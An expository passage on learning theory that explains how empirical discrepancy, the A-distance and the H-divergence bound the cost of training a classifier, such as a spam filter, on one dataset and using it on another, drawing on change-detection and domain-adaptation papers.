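# Empirical discrepancy and uniform convergence: bounding the effect of training on one dataset rather than another

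## How a distance between two datasets bounds the cost of swapping them

In statistical learning theory, the empirical discrepancy between two datasets is the largest difference in average loss that any model in a given class shows between them. When this distance is small, a model in the class with the lowest average loss on one dataset has close to the lowest on the other. A 2004 test for changes in data streams used a distance of this kind. Over the following years, theorists used it to bound error in domain adaptation, the study of models that learn in one setting and work in another. By 2020, researchers had also used it in proofs about learning when an adversary rewrites whole datasets.

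Suppose a company wants a spam filter and has two archives of e-mail, S₁ and S₂, each with 10,000 messages labeled spam or not spam. S₂ comes from the people whose mail the filter will sort. S₁ came from a contractor, and the company knows little about how he got it, but trains on it anyway. How much worse can the resulting filter be than one trained on S₂? *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) lists this as one of two natural questions to ask when training data and test data differ. The other, more familiar question concerns one model rather than two, and is how far the model's average loss on its training data is from its loss in use.

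### Loss, risk and training

A loss function measures how wrong a single prediction is. For a spam filter, the usual choice is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. For a model that forecasts tomorrow's temperature, the loss might be the square of the error in degrees.

The risk R(h) of a model h is its expected loss on a fresh example from the distribution it will face, so a filter with risk 0.03 gets about three messages in a hundred wrong in the long run. Nobody has that distribution, so the company can't compute the risk, but it can compute the empirical risk R̂(h), which is the average loss over a dataset. A filter that mislabels 400 of the 10,000 messages in S₁ has an empirical risk of 0.04 on S₁.

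Empirical risk can be badly misleading. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces spam filtering with a naive filter that memorises every message a user has marked as spam. The filter makes no mistakes on its training data, but a spammer can get past it by changing one word.

The standard defence is to restrict training in advance to a set of models called the hypothesis class, H. One small class contains every filter of the form "spam if the message has more than t exclamation marks", one for each threshold t. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks the member of H with the lowest empirical risk. Theorists judge the result by its excess risk, which is the chosen model's risk minus the lowest risk in H. A filter with zero excess risk can still be poor, because even the best threshold works badly if counting exclamation marks is a poor way to spot spam.

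### Uniform convergence

For one fixed model, the average loss on a large sample settles near the risk. Hoeffding's inequality gives the speed. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the m examples are independent draws from the distribution, then

P( |R̂(h) − R(h)| > ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2mε²).

With 10,000 messages, the chance that the two differ by more than 0.02 is below one in a thousand.

ERM, however, uses the data to choose a model rather than evaluating a fixed one. Suppose a class contains 1,000 filters, each of which labels messages by flipping its own fair coin, so that each has risk 0.5. On a dataset of ten messages, there is about a 62 per cent chance that at least one filter labels all ten correctly. ERM will then select such a filter, with an empirical risk of zero. The guarantee therefore has to cover every model in the class at once. In *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies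 of Events to Their Probabilities*, Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) explain that Bernoulli's classical theorem covers the frequency of a single event, while many applications depend on the largest deviation over a whole class of events, all judged from the same sample.

A class H has uniform convergence with rate s(m, δ) if, for every distribution and with probability at least 1 − δ over m independent samples, every model in H has an empirical risk within s(m, δ) of its risk. The rate must shrink to zero as m grows.

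For a finite class, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David derive the rate from Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. Each model strays by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2mε²). The probability that any of the |H| models does so is therefore at most 2|H|·exp(−2mε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

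s(m, δ) = √( ln(2|H|/δ) / (2m) ).

With 1,000 models, 10,000 messages and δ = 0.05, s is about 0.023. With a million models, s rises only to about 0.030, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of models. Sample size matters more, since four times as much data halves s.

Most useful classes are infinite. The class of thresholds on exclamation marks, for example, is infinite if the feature is the share of such marks in the text and the threshold t can be any real number. Yet on m messages these filters can produce only m + 1 different patterns of labels, because raising t changes the pattern only when t passes a message's value. The VC dimension d, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures this kind of limitation as the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because no threshold can call the lower of two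 points spam and the higher one clean. Intervals on a line have dimension 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three points and leaves out the middle one. Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes have dimension 4.

Once m exceeds d + 1, a class of dimension d produces at most (em/d)^d patterns on m points, where e is the base of natural logarithms. This count grows like a power of m, whereas the number of conceivable patterns is 2^m, and its logarithm can take over the role of ln|H|. A sharper argument gives the rate that Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, use for binary classifiers,

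s(m, δ) = C√(d/m) + √( 2·ln(2/δ) / m ),

with C a constant that depends on neither the class nor the data. For binary classification with 0–1 loss, a class has uniform convergence exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The number of parameters is only a rough guide to that dimension. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a class of rounded sine waves with a single parameter, the frequency, and infinite VC dimension.

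The VC dimension ignores the data at hand. Rademacher complexity does not, and it also works for losses other than 0–1. Flip a fair coin for each example in the sample to get a sign σ_i of +1 or −1, and find the model whose losses match the signs best, high where the sign is + and low where it is −. Formally it is the average, over all coin flips, of

sup over h in H of (1/m)·Σ σ_i·ℓ_i(h),

where ℓ_i(h) is the loss of h on example i. A class with one model scores 0, because there is nothing to match with. A class that can produce any pattern of zeros and ones in its losses scores 1/2.

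The signs also split the sample into two groups. When the groups are the same size, the sum above is half the difference between their average losses. Rademacher complexity therefore measures, up to that factor of one half, how large a difference in average loss the class allows between two random halves of a single dataset. For losses in [0, 1], the corresponding rate in Konstantinov and colleagues is twice the Rademacher complexity plus 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2m) ).

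### The two-dataset inequality

Write R̂₁(h) and R̂₂(h) for the empirical risks of h on S₁ and S₂. The empirical discrepancy is

D = sup over h in H of |R̂₁(h) − R̂₂(h)|.

Let h₁ be the ERM model of S₁ and h₂ the ERM model of S₂. Three steps bound the cost of having trained on S₁:

1. R̂₂(h₁) ≤ R̂₁(h₁) + D, since no model's average loss differs by more than D between the datasets.
2. R̂₁(h₁) ≤ R̂₁(h₂), since h₁ has the lowest average loss on S₁.
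3. R̂₁(h₂) ≤ R̂₂(h₂) + D, for the same reason as step 1.

Together they give

R̂₂(h₁) ≤ R̂₂(h₂) + 2D.

The model h₁, trained on S₁, has a loss on S₂ at most 2D higher than that of h₂, the best model in the class on S₂. The factor of 2 arises because h₁'s loss may be up to D lower on S₁ than on S₂, while h₂'s may be up to D higher.

These steps involve no randomness, so the inequality holds whether S₁ is a fair sample, a hand-picked selection, the output of another program or data chosen by somebody who wants the filter to fail. Konstantinov and colleagues rely on this when they apply the discrepancy to data that was not drawn from any distribution.

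Hajek and Raginsky (2019) state this argument as the "mismatched minimization lemma" in *ECE 543*, their lecture notes on learning theory. If two functions on the same domain never differ by more than ε, then a minimiser of one comes within 2ε of the minimum of the other. The lemma also has a version with a single ε, which doesn't require a minimiser. Here it gives R̂₂(h) ≤ R̂₁(h) + D for any model h in H, however the company obtained it. This matters because training seldom finds the exact minimum. If training stops within η of the lowest empirical risk on S₁, step 2 gains an extra η term and the final bound becomes 2D + η.

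So far the guarantee concerns 10,000 particular messages. To reach future mail, suppose that S₂ is a clean sample: m independent draws from the distribution the filter will face. With probability at least 1 − δ, every R̂₂(h) lies within s of R(h), where s = s(m, δ), and then every R̂₁(h) lies within D + s of R(h). The lemma with ε = D + s gives

R(h₁) − min over h in H of R(h) ≤ 2D + 2s.

The only random event here concerns S₂, so the bound would hold even if an attacker read S₂ before composing S₁, though D would reflect the attacker's choice of S₁.

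This inequality is useful when nobody knows which of several datasets is clean, because a dataset close to a clean one is nearly as safe to train on. It is little help when S₂ is known to be clean, since if the company had trained on S₂, the same lemma would have bounded the excess risk by 2s, which is never larger than the bound for S₁. Clean datasets are also close to each other. If S₁ and S₂ both come from the same distribution, each average is within its own s of the risk, so D is at most the sum of the two values of s and tends to zero as the samples grow.

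D depends on both the class H and the data. It is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, but it can be zero for datasets with no messages in common if every model in H has the same average loss on both. Adding models to H can raise D but never lower it. If H contains a filter for every conceivable labelling, two datasets with no shared messages have D = 1, because some filter gets all of S₁ right and all of S₂ wrong. If S₁ is a copy of S₂ with r of the m examples altered, and losses lie in [0, 1], then D is at most r/m for any class. Altering one message in a hundred therefore raises the trained model's average loss on the original data by at most 0.02.

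### A worked example

Let the class have three filters, with these error rates:

| Filter | Empirical risk on S₁ | Empirical risk on S₂ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| b | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| c | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The largest difference is 0.08, so D = 0.08 and the bound is 0.16. Training on S₁ picks filter a, which has an error rate of 0.18 on S₂. Training on S₂ would have picked b, which has an error rate of 0.12 on S₂, so the swap raised the error rate by 0.06, which is within the bound.

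The bound is loose by 0.10 for two reasons. It allows filter b's error rate to change by the full 0.08 between datasets, when it changes by only 0.02, which accounts for 0.06 of the slack. It also allows for a tie between a and b on S₁, where a leads by 0.04, which accounts for the other 0.04. If S₂ is a clean sample of 1,000 messages and δ = 0.05, the finite-class rate for three models is about 0.049, and the bound on the true excess risk of filter a is 0.16 + 0.098, or roughly 0.26. That is a weak guarantee for an error rate, and more than a third of the 0.26 comes from sampling error.

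Despite this slack, no constant below 2 would hold for every pair of datasets. Suppose a class contains two filters, a with error rates 0.10 on S₁ and 0.15 on S₂, and b with 0.11 and 0.06. Both rates change by 0.05, in opposite directions, so D = 0.05 and the bound is 2D = 0.10. Training on S₁ picks a, whose error rate on S₂ is 0.15 − 0.06 = 0.09 higher than b's. If a's lead on S₁ shrinks towards zero while both differences stay at 0.05, this gap on S₂ approaches the bound of 0.10.

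Filter c played no part in either choice, but it could have made the bound useless. If its error rate on S₂ were 0.90 instead of 0.25, D would rise to 0.60 and the bound to 1.20, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. The actual cost would still be 0.06. The bound can be this loose because D is a supremum over every model in the class, including ones that no training run would return. *Positional Attention* (2024), a paper on neural networks that learn to carry out algorithms, attributes the looseness of a discrepancy bound to this worst case, which ignores the training procedure.

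### Average loss, parameters and single predictions

The bound 2D limits average loss, and two filters with the same average loss can still disagree about many messages. Suppose filter a mislabels ten messages out of every hundred in each archive, and filter b mislabels ten others. Both filters have an empirical risk of 0.10 on both archives, so D = 0 and swapping the archives does not change the average loss. Which filter training produces may depend on how the software breaks ties. The two filters label 20 messages in every hundred differently, and if the ten that a gets wrong all come from one bank, that bank's customers will notice which filter is used.

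Parameters are even less constrained, because reordering the units within a layer of a neural network, together with their connections, changes the parameters without changing any prediction.

One family of methods does better. Kernel methods, such as support vector machines and kernel ridge regression, treat each model as a point in a space of functions and minimise the average loss plus a penalty, λ times the squared length of that point. For these, with a convex loss, Mansour and colleagues bound the change at every single input x and label y:

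|ℓ(h₁(x), y) − ℓ(h₂(x), y)| ≤ κσ·√(disc/λ).

Here the models h₁ and h₂ minimise the penalised loss on their respective datasets, κ bounds the size of an input as measured by the kernel, and σ bounds how fast the loss changes with the prediction. The term disc is similar to D but compares models with each other instead of with the labels. The theorem assumes that one function in the class produced the labels of both datasets.

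Its proof again adds two gaps, one at each trained model. The penalty is a squared length, which curves upward in every direction, so each training objective has a single lowest point, and two objectives that nearly agree must have their lowest points close together. The squared distance between the two models is at most disc/λ, which bounds the difference in their parameters as well as in their predictions.

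The bound grows with the square root of the discrepancy, so a small discrepancy can still allow a much larger change in loss. With κ = σ = 1 and λ = 0.1, a discrepancy of 0.001 allows the loss on an individual message to change by 0.1, which is a hundred times the discrepancy. A weaker penalty allows a larger change. The theorem does not cover neural networks, because their loss is not convex in the parameters. Two training runs on the same data can end at distant parameters with almost equal average loss.

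## 2004: a distance between samples that finite data can estimate

The empirical discrepancy compares two datasets only through the models in one class. Before 2004, theorists who studied data that change over time mostly used total variation distance, which has no such restriction. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Bartlett (1992), in *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution*, let the distribution of examples move by at most U in total variation from one example to the next. His bound on the error falls as examples accumulate, then levels off at a value that depends on U, because old examples go out of date. Barve and Long (1996), in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*, showed that the largest drift per step a learner can tolerate while staying within ε of the best classifier in a class of VC dimension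 d is of order ε³/d, up to a logarithmic factor.

These theorems assume that the drift is at most U, so nobody has to measure that distance. A company with two archives of e-mail has only the archives, so it needs a distance that it can estimate from them.

### Two objections to total variation

Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke (2004), in *Detecting Change in Data Streams*, had a similar need. They wanted a program that monitors a stream of data, such as strength measurements of beams leaving a factory, and raises an alarm when the process behind the data changes. They objected to total variation for two reasons.

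The first is that it reacts to differences nobody cares about. Draw numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, then do the same but throw away every number whose ninth decimal is 5. The two distributions are 0.1 apart in total variation, although no practical use of the numbers would be affected. (Kifer and colleagues put the distance in an example of this kind at 0.2, because their definition of total variation has an extra factor of 2.)

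The second objection is that samples of bounded size can't reveal total variation. For this they relied on Batu, Fortnow and colleagues (2000), who studied distributions over n possible values in *Testing that distributions are close*. For any test, some pairs of distributions are far apart in total variation, but the test can't distinguish them until the samples reach the order of n^(2/3) points. The 2000 proof had gaps, which Batu, Fortnow and colleagues (2010) acknowledged in *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, but Valiant has since proved the result by other means.

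The later version describes a pair of distributions that are hard to tell apart. With n = 1,000,000, both distributions spread half their probability evenly over the same 10,000 "heavy" values. Each spreads the other half evenly over 250,000 "light" values that the other never produces, so their total variation distance is 1/2. Suppose a test draws 1,000 points from each of two sources to decide whether the sources are the same. The test has to work however the values are relabeled, so it can rely only on how often values repeat. About one light value will appear in both samples if the sources are the same, and none will if they differ. But about 25 heavy values will appear in both samples either way, give or take 5, and nothing marks a value as heavy or light. One extra shared value is too few to detect against that random variation. The expected number of shared light values grows with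 the square of the sample size, while the random variation grows only in proportion to the sample size, and the two become comparable at around n^(2/3) points.

Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, established how many samples are needed to tell whether two distributions over n possible values are identical or at least ε apart in L1 distance (twice the total variation). The number is of order n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) or n^(1/2)/ε², whichever is larger. They note that telling a small distance from a large one is harder, and takes on the order of n/log n samples for constant ε. The company would face this harder problem, because its archives surely differ a little and it wants to know by how much. On the real line n has no limit, so no finite sample size is enough for every pair of distributions.

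### The A-distance

Kifer and colleagues responded by fixing in advance a family A of sets that the user cares about. The A-distance between distributions P₁ and P₂ is

d_A(P₁, P₂) = 2·sup over A in A of |P₁(A) − P₂(A)|.

For a dataset S, write S(A) for the share of its points that fall in A. The empirical version is

d_A(S₁, S₂) = 2·sup over A in A of |S₁(A) − S₂(A)|.

If A contains every event, this distance is twice the total variation distance. Using fewer sets cannot increase it. Someone monitoring pollution on a map might choose rectangles or circles, while intervals are the natural choice for a single measurement. A set with a large difference also shows where the change happened, for example among messages of 200 to 300 words.

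The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, already a standard tool, compares two samples on a line by the largest gap between their cumulative distribution functions, which record the share of points below each value x. If A is the family of half-lines (−∞, x), the A-distance is twice this statistic. Intervals can reveal changes that half-lines partly miss. Suppose one sample has points at 1, 2, 9 and 10 and another has points at 4, 5, 6 and 7. The shares of the two samples in any half-line differ by at most 0.5, but the interval from 4 to 7 contains none of the first sample and all of the second, a difference of 1.

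The 2004 paper is about unlabelled points, but the definition also works for labelled ones. For each spam filter h in H, let the collection A contain the set of labelled messages that h gets wrong. The fraction of S in that set is the empirical risk of h on S, and half of d_A(S₁, S₂) is the empirical discrepancy D.

### Why samples suffice

Let Π_A(n) be the largest number of different subsets that the sets in A can pick out from n points. If S₁ and S₂ each hold m independent draws, from P₁ and P₂ respectively, Theorem 3.1 of Kifer and colleagues gives

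P( some A in A has | |P₁(A) − P₂(A)| − |S₁(A) − S₂(A)| | ≥ ε ) < 4·Π_A(2m)·exp(−mε²/4).

When A has finite VC dimension d, Π_A(2m) grows only polynomially in m, so the exponential term eventually dominates. The bound does not depend on the number of possible values in the domain.

For the proof, Kifer and colleagues refer to the classical analysis of Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It runs roughly as follows.

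1. Separate the samples. By the triangle inequality, the two differences can be ε apart on a set A only if S₁(A) is at least ε/2 away from P₁(A), or S₂(A) is at least ε/2 away from P₂(A).
2. Imagine a second sample. Nobody knows P₁(A), so suppose there were m further points S₁′ from P₁. If S₁ is off by ε/2 on some set A, then about half the time S₁′(A) lies on the other side of P₁(A), and S₁ and S₁′ differ on A by at least ε/2. A large error in S₁ is therefore at most about twice as likely as a large difference between S₁ and S₁′.
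3. Swap points at random. All 2m points come from P₁, so dealing them out again at random between S₁ and S₁′ changes no probabilities. Hold the points fixed and let only the dealing be random. For a single set A, the chance that the halves differ by ε/2 or more is at most about 2·exp(−mε²/4), by a relative of Hoeffding's inequality.
4. Count the patterns. On these 2m points the sets in A produce at most Π_A(2m) different subsets, so the union bound multiplies the chance in step 3 by that number.

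Steps 2 to 4 give a bound of 4·Π_A(2m)·exp(−mε²/4) for each sample. Adding the two bounds would give a leading constant of 8 instead of the theorem's 4. The difference matters little because the sample size depends on this constant only through its logarithm.

A second inequality in Theorem 3.1 gives the same bound for the probability that d_A(S₁, S₂) differs from d_A(P₁, P₂) by at least ε. This appears to omit the factor of 2 in the definition of the A-distance. With that factor, an error of ε in the A-distance corresponds to an error of only ε/2 in probability, so including it makes the exponent −mε²/16.

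Suppose the company compares its archives by message length, with A the family of all intervals. How many messages does it need from each archive, so that with 95 per cent confidence every interval's observed difference is within 0.1 of the true one? Intervals pick out n(n + 1)/2 + 1 subsets of n points. (The paper has 0.5n² + 1.5n, which can't be right, since it gives five subsets for two points and there are only four.) For 2m points the count is 2m² + m + 1, and solving

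4·(2m² + m + 1)·exp(−0.0025m) = 0.05

gives about 9,345 messages from each archive. The archives of 10,000 are just large enough. An accuracy of 0.1 in the A-distance itself, with its factor of 2, takes about 42,200.

### Small sets and the relativized discrepancy

The A-distance gives the same weight to a set whose probability falls from 0.5 to 0.4 as to one whose probability falls from 0.1 to 0. The second change is easier to detect because sampling noise is smaller for rare sets. In a sample of 10,000 points, the share that lands in a set of probability 0.5 typically differs from the true probability by about 0.005, compared with about 0.001 for a set of probability 0.01. A uniform margin must be wide enough for the noisiest sets, so it is wider than necessary for rare sets and wastes information about them.

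Kifer and colleagues therefore divide each difference by a quantity that follows the noise. With p̄ the average of P₁(A) and P₂(A), their relativized discrepancy is

φ_A(P₁, P₂) = sup over A in A of |P₁(A) − P₂(A)| / √min(p̄, 1 − p̄).

The fall from 0.5 to 0.4 now scores 0.15, and the fall from 0.1 to 0 scores 0.45. A close variant, Ξ_A, uses √(p̄(1 − p̄)) as the denominator. When working with samples, shares of points again replace the probabilities.

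Three theorems cover φ_A when A has VC dimension d. Theorem 3.2 compares a sample of n points with its own distribution and bounds the chance that φ_A exceeds ε by (2n)^d·exp(−nε²/4). Theorem 3.3 gives the same bound for two samples of size n from one distribution, and so limits false alarms. Theorem 3.4 allows the distributions to differ. The chance that φ_A(S₁, S₂) is more than ε away from φ_A(P₁, P₂) is at most

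(2m₁)^d·exp(−m₁ε²/16) + (2m₂)^d·exp(−m₂ε²/16).

Its proof uses the triangle inequality for φ_A, which Ben-David, Gehrke and Kifer (2004) prove in the appendix to an alternative version of the paper but not in the published version. By this inequality, an error of ε requires one sample to be at least ε/2 from its own distribution, and substituting ε/2 for ε in Theorem 3.2 changes the 4 in the exponent to 16.

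The gain is largest for an interval that was empty in the first sample and holds a share η of the second. The difference is η and p̄ is η/2, so φ_A is at least √(2η). Theorem 3.3 squares this value, so its exponent is −mη/2, where Theorem 3.1 would have −mη²/4. Kifer and colleagues conclude that 30/η points should be enough to be 99 per cent sure that the change is real, compared with an order of 1/η² under Theorem 3.1. Their figure leaves out a logarithmic factor, however. Solving the inequalities for intervals, which have d = 2, gives these sample sizes:

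| Share η in the new interval | 30/η | Theorem 3.3 | Theorem 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 300 | 355 | about 10,050 |
| 0.01 | 3,000 | about 4,570 | about 1.4 million |

With 3,000 points and η = 0.01, the bound in Theorem 3.3 is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. Even so, the relativized version needs about 1/300 as many points as the plain one.

### The stream experiments

Kifer and colleagues detect changes in a data stream by comparing two windows of points. The reference window holds the first points after the last detected change and stays fixed, while the other slides forward with each new point. When the distance between them passes a threshold, the program reports a change and starts again with new windows. It runs several pairs of different sizes at once, because short windows detect large, sudden changes and long ones detect small changes that persist.

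Such a program makes a comparison at every new point, so even a stream that never changes will eventually produce a false alarm, and one can only limit the rate. Kifer and colleagues choose n and p and set the threshold so that an unchanging stream triggers an alarm within n points with probability at most p. For continuous data, the right threshold doesn't depend on the distribution, because their statistics depend only on the order of the points. They could therefore find it by simulating 500 streams of uniform random numbers.

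Their test streams each had two million simulated points, and the distribution changed every 20,000 points, making 99 changes per stream. The two windows in a pair were the same size, either 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 points. They compared five statistics: the Wilcoxon test, which detects a tendency towards larger values in one sample; Kolmogorov–Smirnov on half-lines (KS) and on intervals (KSI); and φ and Ξ, both on half-lines.

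On five control streams with no change, the stricter thresholds (n = 50,000, p = 0.05) produced on average 1.4 false alarms per two million points for Wilcoxon, 0.6 for KS, 1.8 for KSI, 1.6 for φ and 1.8 for Ξ. The looser thresholds (n = 20,000) produced 8, 8, 9.8, 3.6 and 7.2, respectively.

The next table gives the results for the stricter thresholds. Each cell gives the number of changes reported on time, then the number of reports that were late or false. The third row appears only in the version by Ben-David and his co-authors.

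| Stream | Wilcoxon | KS | KSI | φ | Ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, changing width | 0 / 4 | 25 / 15 | 52 / 27 | 86 / 13 | 85 / 9 |
| 90% normal, 10% uniform, changing mix | 0 / 0 | 0 / 7 | 2 / 9 | 12 / 27 | 12 / 18 |
| 10% normal, 90% uniform, changing mix | 0 / 4 | 3 / 14 | 9 / 24 | 2 / 9 | 5 / 9 |
| Normal | 6 / 16 | 9 / 27 | 10 / 26 | 11 / 31 | 16 / 22 |
| Exponential | 6 / 34 | 9 / 26 | 4 / 14 | 5 / 18 | 4 / 20 |
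| Binomial | 25 / 30 | 20 / 26 | 13 / 15 | 11 / 18 | 15 / 23 |
| Poisson | 31 / 26 | 16 / 27 | 10 / 18 | 9 / 17 | 17 / 11 |

In the first stream, the distribution widens and narrows symmetrically, changing mostly at the edges, where probability is low. φ and Ξ were designed for this case. φ made 99 reports for 99 changes. Fewer than two false alarms were expected, so it probably found nearly all of the changes. The Wilcoxon test found none on time, because a symmetric change doesn't make values higher or lower overall.

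No statistic detected even a third of the changes on time in any other stream, and on exponential data the best detected 9 of 99. Many of these changes were small. In the normal stream, whose standard deviation starts at 5, the mean shifts by at most 0.6 at a time, which at the start changes the probability of any half-line by less than 0.05. Kifer and colleagues concluded that no test is best in all situations. On the binomial and Poisson streams, the old Wilcoxon test detected the most changes on time.

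The experiments support the choice of statistic more than they support Theorem 3.1, which was not used to set the thresholds. With windows of 1,600 points and intervals as the sets, the theorem guarantees accuracy only to within about 0.22 in probability at 95 per cent confidence, which is far too coarse for most of these changes. The data were also one-dimensional and simulated, and the paper left open which sets to use in higher dimensions. *Nonparametric Change Detection in 2D Random Sensor Field*, by He, Ben-David and Tong, applied the method to sensors scattered over a plane. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) also compares pairs of windows from the recent part of a stream, but it uses the average losses of a hypothesis class, so its distance is an empirical discrepancy.

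### Which theorem later authors cite

Later work on domain adaptation took the A-distance from the 2004 paper, along with a guarantee that samples can estimate it, but cites different theorems for that guarantee. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006) cites Theorem 3.2. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) calls its lemma a slight modification of Theorem 3.4. In both online versions of the 2004 paper, the theorem about the A-distance is 3.1, and Theorems 3.2 and 3.4 concern the relativized discrepancy. The two versions number and state these theorems identically, so they don't explain why the citations differ.

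The formulas show what happened more clearly than the citations do. Setting the bound in Theorem 3.4 equal to δ, with m points in each sample, and solving for ε gives

ε = 4·√( (d·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m ),

which is the error term of the 2010 lemma. The 2006 bound has ln(4/δ) in place of ln(2/δ), and that is what Theorem 3.1 gives once its exponent is corrected to −mε²/16 and (2m)^d replaces Π_A(2m). The two error terms are almost equal, so the mismatched citations make very little difference to the later bounds.

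## 2006 to 2010: from a distance between inputs to a bound on error

Kifer and colleagues' stream test compares unlabelled points, which are usually easy to collect. The company's users receive mail all day without marking it as spam or not spam, while the contractor's archive comes with labels. Between 2006 and 2010, Shai Ben-David, who had helped design the stream test, and several co-authors used the A-distance between two such collections to bound the error of a model trained on one and applied to the other.

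A domain is a distribution of inputs together with a rule that labels them. The source domain S supplies the labelled training data, and the target domain T is where the model will be used. R_S(h) and R_T(h) are the risks of a classifier h in the two domains, with 0–1 loss.

The first bound in the 2010 paper by Ben-David and colleagues is the sum of the source risk, twice the total variation distance between the input distributions, and the average difference between the two labelling rules. It holds for any classifier, but total variation has the two problems that led Kifer and colleagues to the A-distance.

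### The H-divergence

The H-divergence is the A-distance for the sets of inputs that the classifiers in H label 1:

d_H(D_S, D_T) = 2·sup over h in H of |P_S(h(x) = 1) − P_T(h(x) = 1)|.

For spam filters, half of this is the largest difference between the two domains in the share of mail that any one filter flags. Let U_S and U_T be unlabelled samples of m inputs each, and let d be the VC dimension of H. Lemma 1 of the 2010 paper states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

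d_H(D_S, D_T) ≤ d_H(U_S, U_T) + 4·√( (d·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m ).

With d = 10, m = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the numerator is about 126 and the last term is about 0.14. The divergence ranges from 0 to 2, so a margin of that size is usable. With the company's 10,000 messages per archive, the margin would be 0.41.

To compute the divergence between two samples, one has to search all of H for the classifier with the largest difference. Lemma 2 turns this search into an ordinary training problem. Mix the two samples, label each message by the archive it came from, and train a classifier in H to tell the archives apart. If err is the lowest error rate that any member of H achieves on this task, then

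d_H(U_S, U_T) = 2·(1 − 2·err).

To see why, suppose that h answers "contractor" on a share p of the contractor's messages and a share q of the users' messages. It mislabels a share 1 − p of the contractor's messages and a share q of the users', so its error rate over both samples is (1 − p + q)/2, and p − q = 1 − 2·err. The lemma assumes that H contains the opposite of each of its classifiers, so the absolute value can be dropped. The divergence is 0.8 if the best classifier gets 70 per cent of the archive labels right, and 0 if it can do no better than guessing.

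Finding the linear classifier with the lowest error rate is intractable, so in practice people minimise a smoother loss and use the error of the resulting classifier. That error may be higher than the minimum, which makes the estimated divergence too low.

In their 2006 paper, Ben-David and colleagues used this estimate to compare three ways of representing words for a program that labels parts of speech. They trained the program on about 2,500 labelled words from the *Wall Street Journal*, with biomedical abstracts as the target domain. They estimated the distance between the two domains from a million unlabelled words, half from each.

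| Representation | Training loss on the source | Estimated distance | Error on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3 million original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 0.253 |
| Random projection to 200 dimensions | 0.254 | 0.223 | 0.561 |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.07 | 0.211 | 0.216 |

With all the features, a classifier could separate finance from medicine with about 5 per cent error, and the part-of-speech labels were easy to fit. The random projection hid the difference between the domains, but also most of the grammatical information. Structural correspondence learning, which describes words by how often they occur alongside words common in both domains, did well on both measures and had the lowest target error.

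### Disagreements, joint error and Theorem 2

The H-divergence compares how often a filter flags mail in two datasets, but the bound on error requires comparing how often two filters disagree in each. The 2006 theorem used the first quantity where its proof required the second. *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, by Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues, corrected the theorem the following year.

The HΔH-divergence is the A-distance for the regions where two members of H disagree:

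d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) = 2·sup over h, h′ in H of |P_S(h(x) ≠ h′(x)) − P_T(h(x) ≠ h′(x))|.

For thresholds on a line, these regions are intervals. The bound also needs the joint error,

λ = min over h in H of ( R_S(h) + R_T(h) ),

which is small if a single filter works well in both domains. Theorem 2 of the 2010 paper takes unlabelled samples U_S and U_T of size m′. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

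R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ½·d_HΔH(U_S, U_T) + 4·√( (2d·ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ)) / m′ ) + λ.

For the proof, let h* be the classifier that attains λ, and let R_S(h, h*) and R_T(h, h*) be the probabilities that h and h* disagree in the source and target domains.

1. R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h*) + R_T(h, h*). Where h is wrong, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree.
2. R_T(h, h*) ≤ R_S(h, h*) + ½·d_HΔH(D_S, D_T). The region where h and h* disagree is one of those in the supremum, and the ½ cancels the factor of 2 in the definition.
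3. R_S(h, h*) ≤ R_S(h) + R_S(h*). Where two classifiers disagree, at least one is wrong.
4. Adding these gives R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ½·d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + R_S(h*) + R_T(h*), and the last two terms sum to λ.
5. Lemma 1, applied to the disagreement regions, replaces the true divergence with the one between samples.

Step 5 keeps the factor of ½, so the sampling term's coefficient could be 2 instead of the paper's 4. With d = 10, 100,000 messages from each domain and δ = 0.05, this change reduces the term from 0.20 to 0.10.

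The first four steps also work with S and T exchanged, so the source and target risks of any model in H differ by at most ½·d_HΔH + λ. The labelled discrepancy is the largest such difference, and it therefore has the same upper bound. By the mismatched minimisation lemma, a model with the lowest source risk has an excess risk of at most d_HΔH + 2λ on the target.

The bound can be far too loose even when λ is zero. In *Lecture 2*, Feng and Tian (2024) give an example due to Hanneke and Kpotufe. Source inputs are uniform between 0 and 2, target inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and in both domains the correct label changes at ½. The interval from 0 to 1 has probability ½ in the source and 1 in the target, so the divergence adds ½ to the bound. But a threshold's target error is at most twice its source error, because half of the source data lie in the target's range, so the target error goes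 to zero as the amount of source data grows. The divergence is symmetric, so it does not reflect that the source covers the target, which makes learning in this direction easy.

### The VC dimension of the disagreement class

For step 5, Ben-David and colleagues needed the VC dimension of the class of disagreement regions. They bounded it by 2d, arguing that a network of threshold units with two hidden units can represent any disagreement between two classifiers. This bound does not hold for every class H.

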